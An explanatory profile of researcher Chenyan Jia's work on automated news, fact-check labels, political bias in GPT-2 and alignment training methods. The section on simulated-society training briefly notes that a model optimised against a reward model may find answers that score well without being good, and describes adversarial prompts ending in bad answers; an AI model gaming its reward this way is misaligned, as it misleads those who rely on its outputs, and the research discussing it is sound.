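# Chenyan Jia: career and research, from journalism studies to Northeastern University

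## Education, appointments and collaborators

Chenyan Jia is an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects what people believe and how people treat political opponents. She trained in journalism and communication and now holds a joint appointment in journalism and computer science. Her research covers news articles written by software, labels that warn readers about false posts, political bias in AI systems that produce text, and software that ranks posts in social media feeds.

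Social media feeds are an example of why this work matters to debates about AI and human values. Platforms use software to order posts differently for each user, and the people who build it have to choose what it should favor. Many platforms favor engagement, such as likes, comments and reposts, because it is easy to count. Interviewed for the Northeastern Global News article *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Jia described social media as "very oriented by the engagement metrics" and hoped that the same algorithms could instead help to reduce affective polarization, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other. Changing the software in this way requires deciding which values it should serve and then testing whether it serves them. Jia and her co-authors have mostly approached that problem with the tools of social science, where researchers have measured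 attitudes through surveys and experiments for decades.

Much of Jia's research belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them for people. An HCI researcher might design a warning label for a post, show it to one randomly chosen group of readers but not another, and compare how far each group believes the post. HCI researchers judge a system by its effect on people, so one that makes few errors can still fail, for instance because nobody trusts it. When a study of AI fact-checks came out in April 2026, Jia similarly told Khoury News, the news service of Northeastern's computing college, that judging AI systems "solely on objective metrics such as accuracy is insufficient" (*For third straight year, Khoury researchers set new publishing benchmark at CHI*).

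Many of the AI systems in these studies are large language models (LLMs). Developers build an LLM by repeatedly adjusting it to better predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The finished model can write text, and it can also classify text into categories described in plain words. Researchers can therefore use an LLM to score thousands of posts that would take human readers weeks.

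Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. A model trained only to predict text tends to reproduce what its training text contains, including prejudices, so developers train it further to give answers that people judge to be better. Jia has co-written several papers on this kind of training. Alignment also applies to systems that don't generate text. For example, a feed-ranking algorithm that maximizes engagement may work as designed and still promote posts that its users would rather see less of.

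### Degrees in China and Texas

According to her profile at Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, Jia earned two bachelor's degrees in Wuhan: a BA in communication from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and, as a dual degree, a BA in English from Wuhan University. She then earned an MA in communication at Peking University and a PhD in journalism and media at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin).

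None of the four degrees is in computer science. Jia's move towards computing first shows in her collaborators at UT Austin. Researchers from four parts of the university wrote *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label* (2022), a paper on warning labels for false political posts: Jia (Moody College of Communication), Alexander Boltz (Department of Government), Angie Zhang and Min Kyung Lee (School of Information), and Anqing Chen (electrical and computer engineering). The university lists it among the publications of *Protecting Information Integrity*, a project in its Good Systems research program on responsible AI.

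Jia's profile page at Northeastern's journalism school lists the Harrington Dissertation Fellowship, which UT Austin gives to doctoral students, and the Dallas Morning News Fellowship for Journalism Innovation. It also lists an award from AAAI 2021, a large AI conference where she was second author of a paper on political bias in language models. The UT Human–AI Interaction Lab also supported her research.

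### The postdoctoral year at Stanford

After her doctorate, Jia spent one year as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University. She worked in the Program on Democracy and the Internet, according to *Chenyan Jia*, a page on the website of Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. The page lists her interests as political communication, human-computer interaction (HCI), algorithmic bias and computational social science, which uses large data sets and software to study social behavior. Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) supported her research.

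At Stanford, Jia began to publish with Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, and Jeff Hancock, a communication scholar who studies how people behave and trust one another online. They worked on ranking feeds by their likely effect on democratic attitudes, which requires both building a ranking system and measuring attitudes. Jia had experience in both. She was first author of the resulting 2023 paper, written with Bernstein, Hancock, Michelle Lam and one other co-author. According to the abstract on Stanford HAI's site, the team turned an established social science measure of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for an LLM and used the resulting scores to rank posts.

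The collaboration continued after the post ended. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real feeds on the platform X. *Science* published the study in November 2025. By then the team worked at four universities, with Tiziano Piccardi at Johns Hopkins, Martin Saveski at the University of Washington, Jia at Northeastern, and Hancock, Bernstein and the psychologist Jeanne Tsai at Stanford. Jia is listed third of six authors, but the paper credits her, Piccardi and Saveski with equal contributions.

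### The joint post at Northeastern

Jia joined Northeastern in the fall of 2023. She holds a joint appointment in the School of Journalism and Media Innovation, part of the College of Arts, Media and Design, and the Khoury College of Computer Sciences.

Jia publishes in both communication and computer science, which have different academic cultures. Communication scholars write mainly for journals, and her articles have appeared in *New Media & Society*, *Mass Communication and Society* and others. Computer scientists treat a reviewed conference paper as a finished publication, and she has had papers at AAAI, at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers, and at ICWSM, which covers the web and social media.

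Northeastern University's journalism school page lists three areas of research for Jia: how new media technologies influence attitudes and behavior, how to design human-centered AI and align AI with human values, and how to limit the spread of misinformation. Stanford's description of her interests did not mention alignment, but she had worked on it before Northeastern listed it, as second author of a 2022 paper on re-aligning language models with human values.

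She also has ties to Northeastern's Internet Democracy Initiative, a research network. The initiative's *Network Partners* lists the university's provost and the Knight Foundation, a large funder of American journalism, as supporters. Its *Focus Areas* lists subjects including democratic participation, public health and the fairness of communications platforms. The initiative has posted Jia's papers on fact-checking labels and automated journalism as affiliate research, along with the feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

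The Internet Democracy Initiative has also given Jia a small seed grant to start "AI as a Team Member", with Jia as the only principal investigator. In the proposal, included in the initiative's *Research Seed Projects*, Jia writes that most earlier research tried to make individuals better at telling true news from false. According to Jia, much less is known about groups of social media users who discuss a claim together, and even less about what happens when one member is an AI.

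In the proposed experiment, participants work alone or in a group, with or without an AI member, and each participant is in only one of the four conditions. Comparing individuals with groups tests whether discussion helps people spot false claims, and comparing groups with and without the AI tests whether its presence changes how the group works.

Jia plans to build the AI member on ChatGPT using function calling, which lets a model get information from outside software while composing an answer. The bot could then search a wiki and collections of verified information such as third-party fact-checks. Its short-term memory would let it retrieve earlier choices, in imitation of human intuition, and its long-term memory would hold profiles with attributes such as gender, ideology and education.

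The grant's full title, which ends "Human-AI Group Discussion Improves Misinformation Detection", is worded like a finding, but the text is a plan without data. A chatbot with access to fact-checks may raise people's accuracy simply by giving them the answer, in which case the design would show little about the effect of discussion. Comparing one person using the chatbot with a group using it would probably be more informative, because both would have access to the same answers.

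### Two studies of women's health apps

In 2026 Jia co-authored two studies outside news and politics, on "FemTech" apps such as Clue and Flo, which millions of people use to track their periods and fertility. Ghada Alsebayel, a doctoral student, led one study, and Ximena Lainfiesta led the other. Casper Harteveld, a researcher in the College of Arts, Media and Design, is the last-named author of both. Where ending a pregnancy can lead to criminal charges, a record of a missed period can endanger the user, and users often cannot tell from an app's policies what the company does with it.

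*My Body, Their Business*, by Alsebayel, Lainfiesta, Ayesha Fatima, Giovanni Troiano, Jia and Harteveld, examined how users understand apps' data practices and which of them they would accept. The team restated apps' setup consent screens in plain language and analyzed the limits that almost 200 participants set on data collection and commercial use. Khoury News reported that participants strongly rejected the collection of peripheral information such as location. They accepted commercial uses of their data only when the app needed them to function.

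Participants were also more willing to accept a data practice when they saw it in a sleek app interface than when they read about it in plain language. This is the most troubling result, because companies rely on the consent screen as evidence that users agreed. If polish alone raises acceptance, some of the people who tapped "agree" would have refused the same practice if it had been described more plainly.

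The companion study, *"I Want My Data To Be Used Purposely"*, by Lainfiesta, Alsebayel, Jia and Harteveld, looked at what users expect of an app in return for their data. The researchers concluded from nearly 200 survey responses that women judge these apps much as they would a relationship, by trust, reciprocity, dignity and agency. Many participants saw their health data as an extension of themselves. Alsebayel said participants described it as "a personal betrayal" when an app violated their expectations.

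Both papers appeared at CHI, the main international conference on HCI, in Barcelona in April 2026. *My Body, Their Business* was a full paper and its companion was a poster. They share four authors and have samples of about the same size, so they may draw on the same respondents, and it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations. Both also rely on self-reports. Someone who objects to location tracking in a survey may still use an app that does it, particularly if the alternatives are no better.

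### Co-authors and credit

Jia rarely publishes alone. In her fields, the first-named author has usually done the most work on a study, and the last-named author often heads the research group behind it.

Jia wrote her papers on training language models with her longtime collaborators Ruibo Liu and Soroush Vosoughi, both computer scientists. Her two Northeastern University profiles list five such papers, published between 2021 and 2024 at the leading AI conferences AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Liu is first author and Vosoughi last author on all five, while Jia is second on three and third on two. Liu and Vosoughi therefore deserve more credit than Jia for building these methods.

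Jia more often leads the studies of how people respond to AI. She is first author and Min Kyung Lee is last author of both the 2022 paper on warning labels and the 2026 paper on how media experts rate AI fact-checks. Boltz and Zhang worked on both papers. Jia studies how social media feeds are ranked with Bernstein and Hancock. Her work with Harteveld's group is the exception, because she joined projects that others led.

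Her collaborations in journalism research date from her years in Texas. She wrote with Thomas Johnson about whether readers choose automated news selectively, and with Martin Riedl and Samuel Woolley about newsrooms' use of automation in China and the United States. Johnson and Jia also co-wrote a 2023 study, led by Taeyoung Lee, now at the University of Houston, on how social media users became misinformed about COVID-19. Jia and Lee then wrote *Journalistic interventions matter* (2024), on how Americans perceive fact-checking labels from different sources.

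## Studies of automated news and fact-checking

Much of Jia's research on news is about whether readers care if a story or correction comes from a person, a crowd or a machine. Jia showed people similar text under different bylines, because real articles by people and by software differ in more than their authors. News organizations mostly use software for routine subjects such as sports results and company earnings. If randomly chosen groups respond differently to the same text, the byline is the likely cause.

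### Bylines and partisan readers

In automated journalism, software writes news with little or no human help. By 2021 some newsrooms had extended it to politics. In *Source Credibility Matters*, Jia and Johnson (2021) cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, which began automating political news in 2018. Earlier research had suggested that partisans might accept an unwelcome story more readily from software than from a reporter, because many people assume that machines are neutral. Researchers call this rule of thumb the machine heuristic.

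Jia and Johnson tested whether an algorithm's byline would weaken selective exposure, people's tendency to choose news that matches their views. In 2019 they recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of 351. Each participant read three stories on gun control and three on abortion. The researchers told 189 participants that a staff reporter named Jim Richard had written the stories, and told the other 162 that an algorithm called Automated Insights had. All the stories appeared to come from one fictional news site, so no real outlet's reputation could affect the answers.

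Participants were more inclined to select stories that matched their political views, and rated them as more credible than stories that challenged those views, whether the byline named an algorithm or a human reporter. When the byline did make a difference, participants favored the human reporter. People who agreed with a gun-rights story were more willing to read it if it was attributed to a reporter.

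The experiment measured selection indirectly, because participants answered those questions on seven-point scales after reading each story. People usually choose a story from its headline, before reading it. The researchers also excluded 250 people who gave incomplete answers. Losing so many participants may have left the two groups no longer comparable, particularly if one byline led more people to drop out than the other.

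In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) studied the relative hostile media effect, in which partisans see more bias in a story that leans against their side than their opponents see in the same story. It is a version, for slanted news, of the hostile media effect, which is partisans' tendency to see neutral news as biased against them. Earlier research had found a stronger effect when the source was a journalist than when it was a college student. Jia and Liu reasoned that an algorithm might also produce a weaker effect because it is a less credible source.

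To test this, the researchers needed headlines that differed in slant but little else, so they used a language model that Liu, Jia and Vosoughi had trained on 364,986 news stories from 22 outlets. The model found the slanted part of a real headline about Donald Trump and rewrote it to lean the other way or to be neutral. In January 2021, 511 participants each rated 15 headlines for bias and credibility. The researchers attributed the headlines to a human, an algorithm or an algorithm with human help.

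The relative hostile media effect appeared under all three bylines. Participants rated news under the human byline as more credible than news under either of the other two. The gap between Trump's supporters and opponents was wider for anti-Trump headlines than for pro-Trump ones, and for anti-Trump headlines it depended partly on the byline.

Jia and Liu left the model's grammatical mistakes in because they feared that editing would add bias. One headline read "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of the Union Ratings". Every group saw the same mistakes, so the comparison between bylines is still fair. However, readers may forgive such mistakes more easily in software than in a professional reporter. If so, the study understates how much more people trusted the human.

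The credibility result fits a 2020 meta-analysis by Graefe and Bohlken, which Jia and Liu cite. Across 12 studies, people rated news as slightly less credible when researchers attributed it to an algorithm, but their ratings did not differ between articles actually written by humans and by algorithms. Readers at the time therefore doubted the machine as an author more than they doubted its writing. These studies predate ChatGPT, and Jia and Liu noted that audiences then knew little about automation. Many more people have now used software that writes, so the effect of attributing news to an algorithm may be larger or smaller today.

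Jia later moved from studying readers to studying newsrooms. She wrote *Promises and perils of automated journalism* (2023) with Riedl and Woolley, and Northeastern University lists it among her main publications. The paper is about algorithms, experimentation and "teachers of machines" in China and the United States. Its subject usefully complements the byline experiments, which treat human and machine authors as alternatives even though people design the software and decide what it should cover.

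### Who should label false posts

A fact-checking label is a notice on a post saying that its content is disputed or false. In March 2022, Jia and Lee surveyed 1,003 US adults about labels from professional fact-checkers, news organizations, ordinary users and software. After seeing an example label, respondents rated each source from 1 to 7 for how effective its labels were and how confident they felt in them. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

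| Source of the label | Average rating | Gap to fact-checkers (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party fact-checkers | 4.24 | – |
| News media | 4.12 | 0.09 |
| Algorithms | 4.02 | 0.16 |
| Other users | 3.88 | 0.26 |

The last column gives the effect size, or d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Fact-checkers scored 0.22 points higher than algorithms, and individual ratings had a spread of about 1.35 points, so d is 0.16. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.16, a randomly chosen rating for fact-checkers would be higher than one for algorithms only about 55% of the time.

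Fact-checkers' lead over algorithms and users was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The survey found no significant difference between news media and algorithms, or between algorithms and users. The reported test may have missed some real differences because it treated the 4,012 ratings as if each came from a different person, although every respondent rated all four sources. Comparing each person's ratings with one another would probably have detected smaller gaps.

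Republicans rated all four kinds of label lower than Democrats did. Party accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 1% for the label's source, so replacing an algorithm's labels with a professional's would do little to win over Republicans. Jia and Lee advised fact-checkers to choose claims by clear criteria, because Republicans often accuse them of selecting statements in ways that favor Democrats.

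People who trusted the news media more also rated all four kinds of label higher. For labels from fact-checkers and news media, this link was stronger among people who had often seen such labels. Jia and Lee inferred that making labels more visible could make them more effective. A single survey can't establish that, because people who already like labels may notice and remember them more.

The survey asked what people thought of labels but did not test whether the labels changed what they believed. Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022) had measured belief more directly, comparing how accurate people judged hyper-partisan misinformation (false content with a strong political slant) to be when it was labeled by algorithms or by the community. People's opinions of labels can differ from the labels' effect on their beliefs, since someone may prefer a professional in principle and still believe a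 machine's correction.

In April 2026 the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reported on more recent experiments in two countries in which participants saw news posts with fact-checks from humans or AI. The AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

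A platform that followed Jia and Lee's survey would choose professional fact-checkers, but one that followed the reduction in belief might choose AI, at least for progressive users. The results may conflict because the survey measured views about who should judge the truth, while the experiments measured whom people believed after seeing a judgment. Timing may also explain part of the conflict, since an "algorithm" in March 2022 meant something less capable and less familiar than AI does today.

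Results have changed over time, even among experiments. In *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested an early chatbot that correctly identified 90% of false headlines but did not make readers better at telling true from false, whereas human fact-checks did. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 participants and found that fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI was involved.

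All these experiments show readers the correction. On a real platform, it may arrive after most people have seen the post, or never appear. An experiment that shows people a label once also can't test whether they will still believe it a month later, or start to ignore labels after seeing hundreds.

Jia has also studied misinformation about COVID-19 in larger teams. Besides the 2023 study led by Taeyoung Lee, UT Austin lists *Trust in COVID-19 public health information* (2022), led by Verma, and *Misinformation and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (2023), led by Zimmerman. Min Kyung Lee co-authored both.

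### Groups and crowds

Respondents in the 2022 survey rated users' labels lowest, but a crowd can be more accurate than its members. Jia (2024) described a lab experiment in which participants judged real news and misinformation from social media, either alone or in a group that discussed each post. The groups were better than individuals at detecting false posts, but no better than a simulated group whose answer was the majority view of people who had worked alone.

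A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters, even without discussion, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of five about 68%. Discussion lets people share what they know, but it can spread one person's mistake to the rest of the group. Jia concluded that counting votes is the more efficient method.

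Jia could make the same comparison in the planned experiment on groups with an AI member by computing the majority view of the participants who work alone. This would require no extra volunteers.

Letting laypeople discuss a claim before judging it may make their verdict more acceptable, even when discussion does not improve accuracy. In a 2025 study described by JMIR, a publisher of medical research, Martel and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But they could trust a "jury" of laypeople as much as experts, or more, if it was large, had equal numbers from each political group and had discussed the matter.

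Jia and Lee urged platforms to keep working with professional fact-checkers, but Meta has since replaced its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with a version of Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X). Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note becomes visible only when contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) draws on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers about this system. One called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many valued its reach but said that waiting for agreement delays notes and often keeps them from appearing on the most divisive topics. They wanted volunteers to handle simple, low-stakes claims and professionals to investigate the difficult ones.

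### AI fact-checking in 2026

X announced in June 2025 that AI could also write Community Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes one version of this process. After users flag a post, an LLM drafts a note and human contributors rate it. The system can then update the note in response to their feedback.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the first large field evaluation of LLM-written notes, found that they scored higher for helpfulness than human-written notes after adjusting for who saw which notes. Raw ratings are hard to compare because different people see different notes, so the researchers compared how the same raters scored both kinds. They warned that the growth of AI notes could affect which posts get checked and whether human volunteers keep taking part.

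Jia's most recent work on the subject suggests the opposite. The 2026 papers on her Northeastern University profile include *Beyond Accuracy: Experts See AI Fact-Checks as Accurate but Less Useful*, presented at CHI and written with Apoorva Gondimalla, Angie Zhang, David Joseph Mullings, Alexander Boltz and Min Kyung Lee. As the title indicates, the experts mainly criticized the fact-checks' usefulness, not their accuracy. An accurate fact-check can still lack a source for a journalist to quote or the background needed to explain the claim.

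The experts' view can be consistent with the ratings on X, where AI notes compete with notes by unpaid volunteers and a reader may need only a sentence or two of context. Media experts probably hold a fact-check to a professional standard and consider how they could use it. Many of the fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* took a similar position. They already used AI to transcribe interviews, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks, but many did not want it to publish notes without human oversight.

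*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who checked claims with an AI's help. Participants found the underlying evidence useful more often than anything else the system offered. The study also compared a group that received an explanation of the AI's verdict with one that received none. The first group rated the explanations as more useful (d = 0.34, about twice the gap between professional and algorithmic labels in Jia and Lee's survey), but the explanations had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the AI.

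People's trust in a fact-checker may depend on what they think humans and AI are each good at. In the preregistered experiment *When an AI Says It Is False*, 291 US adults saw a human or an AI flag misinformation. The checker relied on evidence or on typical features of fake news, or did not explain its method. Participants trusted humans and AI about equally, but for different reasons. S. Shyam Sundar, who worked on the study, told Penn State that people and AI should ideally work together, but that society will at some level have to "completely automate this whole fact-checking business" because humans cannot keep up with the volume of misinformation.

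## Political bias and human values in language models

Liu, Jia and Vosoughi, who built the headline-rewriting model, also wrote three papers with colleagues on changing what language models write. These papers are Jia's most direct work on alignment. The researchers took their standard for good text from American news outlets in 2021, from collections of moral judgments in 2022 and from other AI models in 2024.

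### Political bias in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) noticed that GPT-2's political leaning changed with small details of the prompt, the text that a model continues. When one prompt stated that a woman named Amy was a Republican, GPT-2 wrote that she would vote for Hillary Clinton. Jia is the second of the paper's six authors.

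To measure such bias, the team trained a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on about 120,000 news articles from ten American outlets, including CNN, NPR, Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers labeled each article liberal or conservative based on its outlet, using a Pew Research Center survey. The classifier could give any text a score from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

In their conference talk, Liu and colleagues illustrated the measure with the prompt "I'm from Massachusetts. I will vote", which GPT-2 continued with "Hillary Clinton". One liberal answer is weak evidence of bias, so the team generated many texts for each of the 50 states, scored them with the classifier, and compared the scores for the 16 "blue" states with the scores for all 50. If naming a state made no difference, the two sets of scores would look alike. The distance between them is the *indirect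 bias*. For the original GPT-2, it was 1.05 for blue states and 1.55 for red ones. These distances have no everyday unit and are useful mainly for comparison.

*Direct bias* covers prompts that name a political side. The researchers calculated indirect bias separately for liberal prompts, such as "I am a democrat", and conservative ones, then took the difference. A model that writes equally partisan text for both sides would score zero.

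Both measures would miss the bias of a model that wrote equally liberal text about every state, whatever the prompt. Its scores would never vary, so both measures would be zero. The authors acknowledged that indirect bias does not show which way a model leans.

To reduce the bias, the team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. They did not retrain GPT-2 from scratch. Instead, they adjusted its internal state as it chose each word, and tried two rewards:

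- The word-list method used 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words. It rewarded GPT-2 for choosing words far from both lists and equally distant from each.
- The classifier method used a second classifier, built on GPT-2 itself. It rewarded text that this classifier could not place on either side, with a probability near 50% for each.

Both methods also penalized GPT-2 for moving too far from its usual predictions, because a model trained only to avoid politics could write nonsense.

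The classifier method worked better on the team's own measures. Averaged over prompts about gender, location and political topics, indirect bias fell from 1.31 to 0.34 and direct bias from 1.07 to 0.29. Indirect bias was highest for immigration, where it fell from 4.27 to 0.33.

Human readers noticed a much smaller change. When 170 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated texts from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), the average fell from 4.72 to about 4.2 with either method. Part of the gap between the human and classifier results probably comes from the test's design. The classifier that judged the results was trained on the same news articles as the one that guided GPT-2, so the classifier method was partly optimized for the test. The judging classifier was also very accurate on news articles, but it may be less accurate on other kinds of text, such as GPT-2's sentences about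 Amy and her vote.

The readers also rated the classifier method's texts more readable than the originals, at 4.93 against 4.33. The originals did better on an automated measure of fluency, but that measure rated text by how closely it resembled GPT-2's usual output, so any successful change would have worsened the result.

Neutrality here meant the midpoint between two groups of American news outlets. That is a reasonable way to define balance between parties, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If only one side's outlets reported a fact, the classifier could label text that repeated it as biased.

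The paper won the Outstanding Paper Award in AAAI's special track on AI for Social Impact, according to Northeastern University's journalism school. Jia's other Northeastern profile lists the award as "Best Paper Award at AAAI 21". Liu, Jia, Jason Wei, Guangxuan Xu and Vosoughi extended the work in *Quantifying and alleviating political bias in language models*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, with Jia again as second author.

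In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined four methods of measuring political bias, one of which compares AI-generated text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Rozado argued that political orientation tests are not enough, because they may be skewed and their fixed answers do not resemble real conversations with AI. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) still uses one such test, the Political Compass, but in several languages. Like the 2021 approach, its method for reducing bias adjusts a model's internal state while the model writes.

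### Learning from edits

A model trained to give acceptable answers can still give unacceptable ones when its context already contains an objectionable answer, whether a malicious user or the model itself wrote it. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this by training a model to repair bad text instead of only imitating good text. Jia is the second of six authors.

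The team began with existing data sets in which each example contains a situation, an objectionable response and an acceptable one. An algorithm assigned a penalty to each insertion, deletion and replacement, and found the series of edits with the lowest total penalty that would turn the bad response into the good one. To turn "I kept the wallet" into "I returned the wallet", for example, it only needs to replace one word. By changing the penalty for each type of edit, the researchers could get several series of edits for the same two texts, which gave them more training examples without more human labor. They then wrote the edits out in plain language and trained a version of GPT-2 on the full sequence of situation, bad response, edits and good response.

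After this training, the model's responses were often acceptable but generic, so the team added a round of reinforcement learning that favored responses suited to the situation. In the best-performing version, another classifier supplied the reward. It had learned to recognize poorly suited responses from examples that paired a situation with a good response to a different situation.

In the main test, 297 people on Mechanical Turk rated how much each edited response improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to an extreme extent). The table shows the average ratings for the best version and two OpenAI models. InstructGPT is a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

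| Data set | Second Thoughts (345 million parameters) | InstructGPT (1.3 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 4.85 | 4.20 | 3.28 |
| MIC | 5.48 | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 5.57 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, as the model that beat it. The team concluded that making models larger does not by itself align them with human values. The ratings support that, but the comparison was uneven because the team trained its own model on examples from these same data sets and gave the OpenAI models only a prompt.

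A further test partly answers this objection. The researchers tried the method on two data sets the model had not trained on, one about truthfulness and one about being helpful, honest and harmless. After a little training on Moral Stories or MIC, the model overtook InstructGPT on truthfulness, but training on ETHICS helped little on the second data set.

The written-out edits also let people correct a poor response by changing one of the edits, sometimes by a single word, and having the model complete the rest. People could make up to three attempts to correct the same errors, and raters then scored the responses between 5.16 and 5.28 for alignment, depending on the data set. InstructGPT's responses, which people had to correct by rewording the prompt, scored between 3.47 and 4.62.

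The values in this study came from the data sets. In MIC, for instance, a chatbot's answers are judged against moral "rules of thumb", and the ETHICS examples concern whether an excuse for refusing an everyday request is acceptable. Crowdworkers rated the results, and their politics affected their ratings. On a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, each step towards Republican lowered the rating of the best version by 0.16 points, after accounting for factors such as age, education and income. The difference between the two ends of the scale is almost a full point, which is larger than the model's lead over InstructGPT on Moral Stories.

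Liu and colleagues suggested that liberal raters may be more familiar with such tasks or that conservatives may be more skeptical of them. The data sets may also reflect liberal moral views more closely, in which case a model that learned them well would get higher ratings from liberals. The analysis can't separate these explanations, and all the factors together accounted for only 14% of the variation in ratings. Even so, it shows that an average rating for "human values" depends on who does the rating.

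### A simulated society

Companies commonly align models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may find answers that score well without being good. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the reward model with recorded discussions among AI agents. Jia is the third of the paper's six authors.

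The team built three simulated societies of 100 agents each, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and two older models. The questions came from a set of 9,662 on controversial or risky subjects. One example is how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. For each question, the simulation had four steps:

1. One agent drafts an answer, drawing on a memory of its earlier answers to similar questions.
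2. Some of the other agents rate the draft and explain their ratings.
3. The first agent revises its answer in light of this feedback.
4. A separate observer, running on ChatGPT and without a memory, rates the draft and the revision.

From these exchanges, the researchers made 169,000 training examples for a much smaller model based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained it in three stages. In the imitation stage, the model learned to make the best-rated of several answers to a question more likely than the others. The required gap grew with the difference in ratings, so if the best answer scored 7, an answer rated 3 had to fall four times as far behind as an answer rated 6. The model then learned to write feedback on answers. In the last stage, called realignment, it received a bad answer as part of the prompt and had to produce both feedback and a better answer. Realignment has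 the same aim as *Second Thoughts are Best* but uses criticism instead of edits.

Human raters scored the finished model 7.35 out of 10 for alignment on a standard set of questions, compared with 5.49 for the starting model and 7.72 for ChatGPT. The finished model's lead over the starting model was larger on an adversarial version, in which the researchers added a bad answer to the end of each prompt. On that version, the finished model scored 8.23, the starting model 2.52 and ChatGPT 8.43. Without the realignment stage, the model scored 6.59. That stage had trained the model on prompts that contained bad answers, however, so the test is better evidence of resistance to this kind of attack than to unfamiliar ones.

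The simulated society may matter less than the paper's framing suggests. In the appendix, a version of the training used data from a single agent, with no peers to give feedback. It scored 7.22 on the standard questions, achieving over 90% of the improvement that the full society produced. Most of the gain on those questions seems to have come from learning from a stronger model. The society made more difference on a test with toxic prompts, where the single-agent version achieved less than a third of the full society's improvement.

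The researchers chose the values that other AI models applied when giving peer feedback. In the prompt, they asked how far an answer matched "shared social values", such as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. Human annotators later judged the finished model by the same criteria. Liu and colleagues described the revised answers as a group consensus, but agents that run on the same model are likely to share its assumptions. The researchers also warned that such simulations may mostly reflect mainstream judgments, and that representing some groups may require models trained on text from those communities.

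The method also keeps some of the weakness it was meant to avoid. The model in training cannot influence its raters, because the discussions end before training begins. But the ratings still substitute for human judgment, and any mistakes the AI raters made became part of the training data.

The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes later work by other researchers that extended the approach to longer conversations between characters in different social roles. Liu and colleagues had suggested longer conversations as a next step, because a model that can ask about the purpose of a request need not refuse everything that sounds dangerous.

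### Statements on AI safety

In comments to Khoury News and Northeastern Global News, Jia discussed fact-checks and social media but did not take a position on catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI.

The nearest thing to a general statement from Jia is in *Second Thoughts are Best*, which she co-wrote. Liu and colleagues listed "AI safety" among the paper's keywords and wrote that, as language models become part of more systems, it is "a matter of utmost societal importance" that the models adhere to shared human values. The paper has six authors, so the statement is not evidence of a view particular to Jia.

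## Ranking social media feeds by democratic values

Jia worked with Liu and Vosoughi on training methods that change what a language model writes. Her research on social media feeds instead uses a language model to judge people's posts, and then moves the posts up or down the feed.

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a 2023 commentary by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes how platforms usually rank posts. AI models predict how likely a user is to reply to each post, share it or react in some other way. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. If a reply counts for 10 points and a like for 1, a post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.6. A post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores 0.4, so it ranks lower even though the user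 is more likely to enjoy it.

The total is the algorithm's objective function, the quantity that engineers design it to maximize. Platforms also use surveys and moderation to correct some of the algorithm's effects, but concern for engagement limits these corrections. According to the commentary, Facebook canceled a plan to downrank posts that users considered "bad for the world" because downranking them made people use Facebook less.

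Ranking for engagement tends to favor hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 audit, found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24) than those in a chronological feed. A newer study of X, described by Stanford University (2026), found that the feed drifts further from what users say they value as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior.

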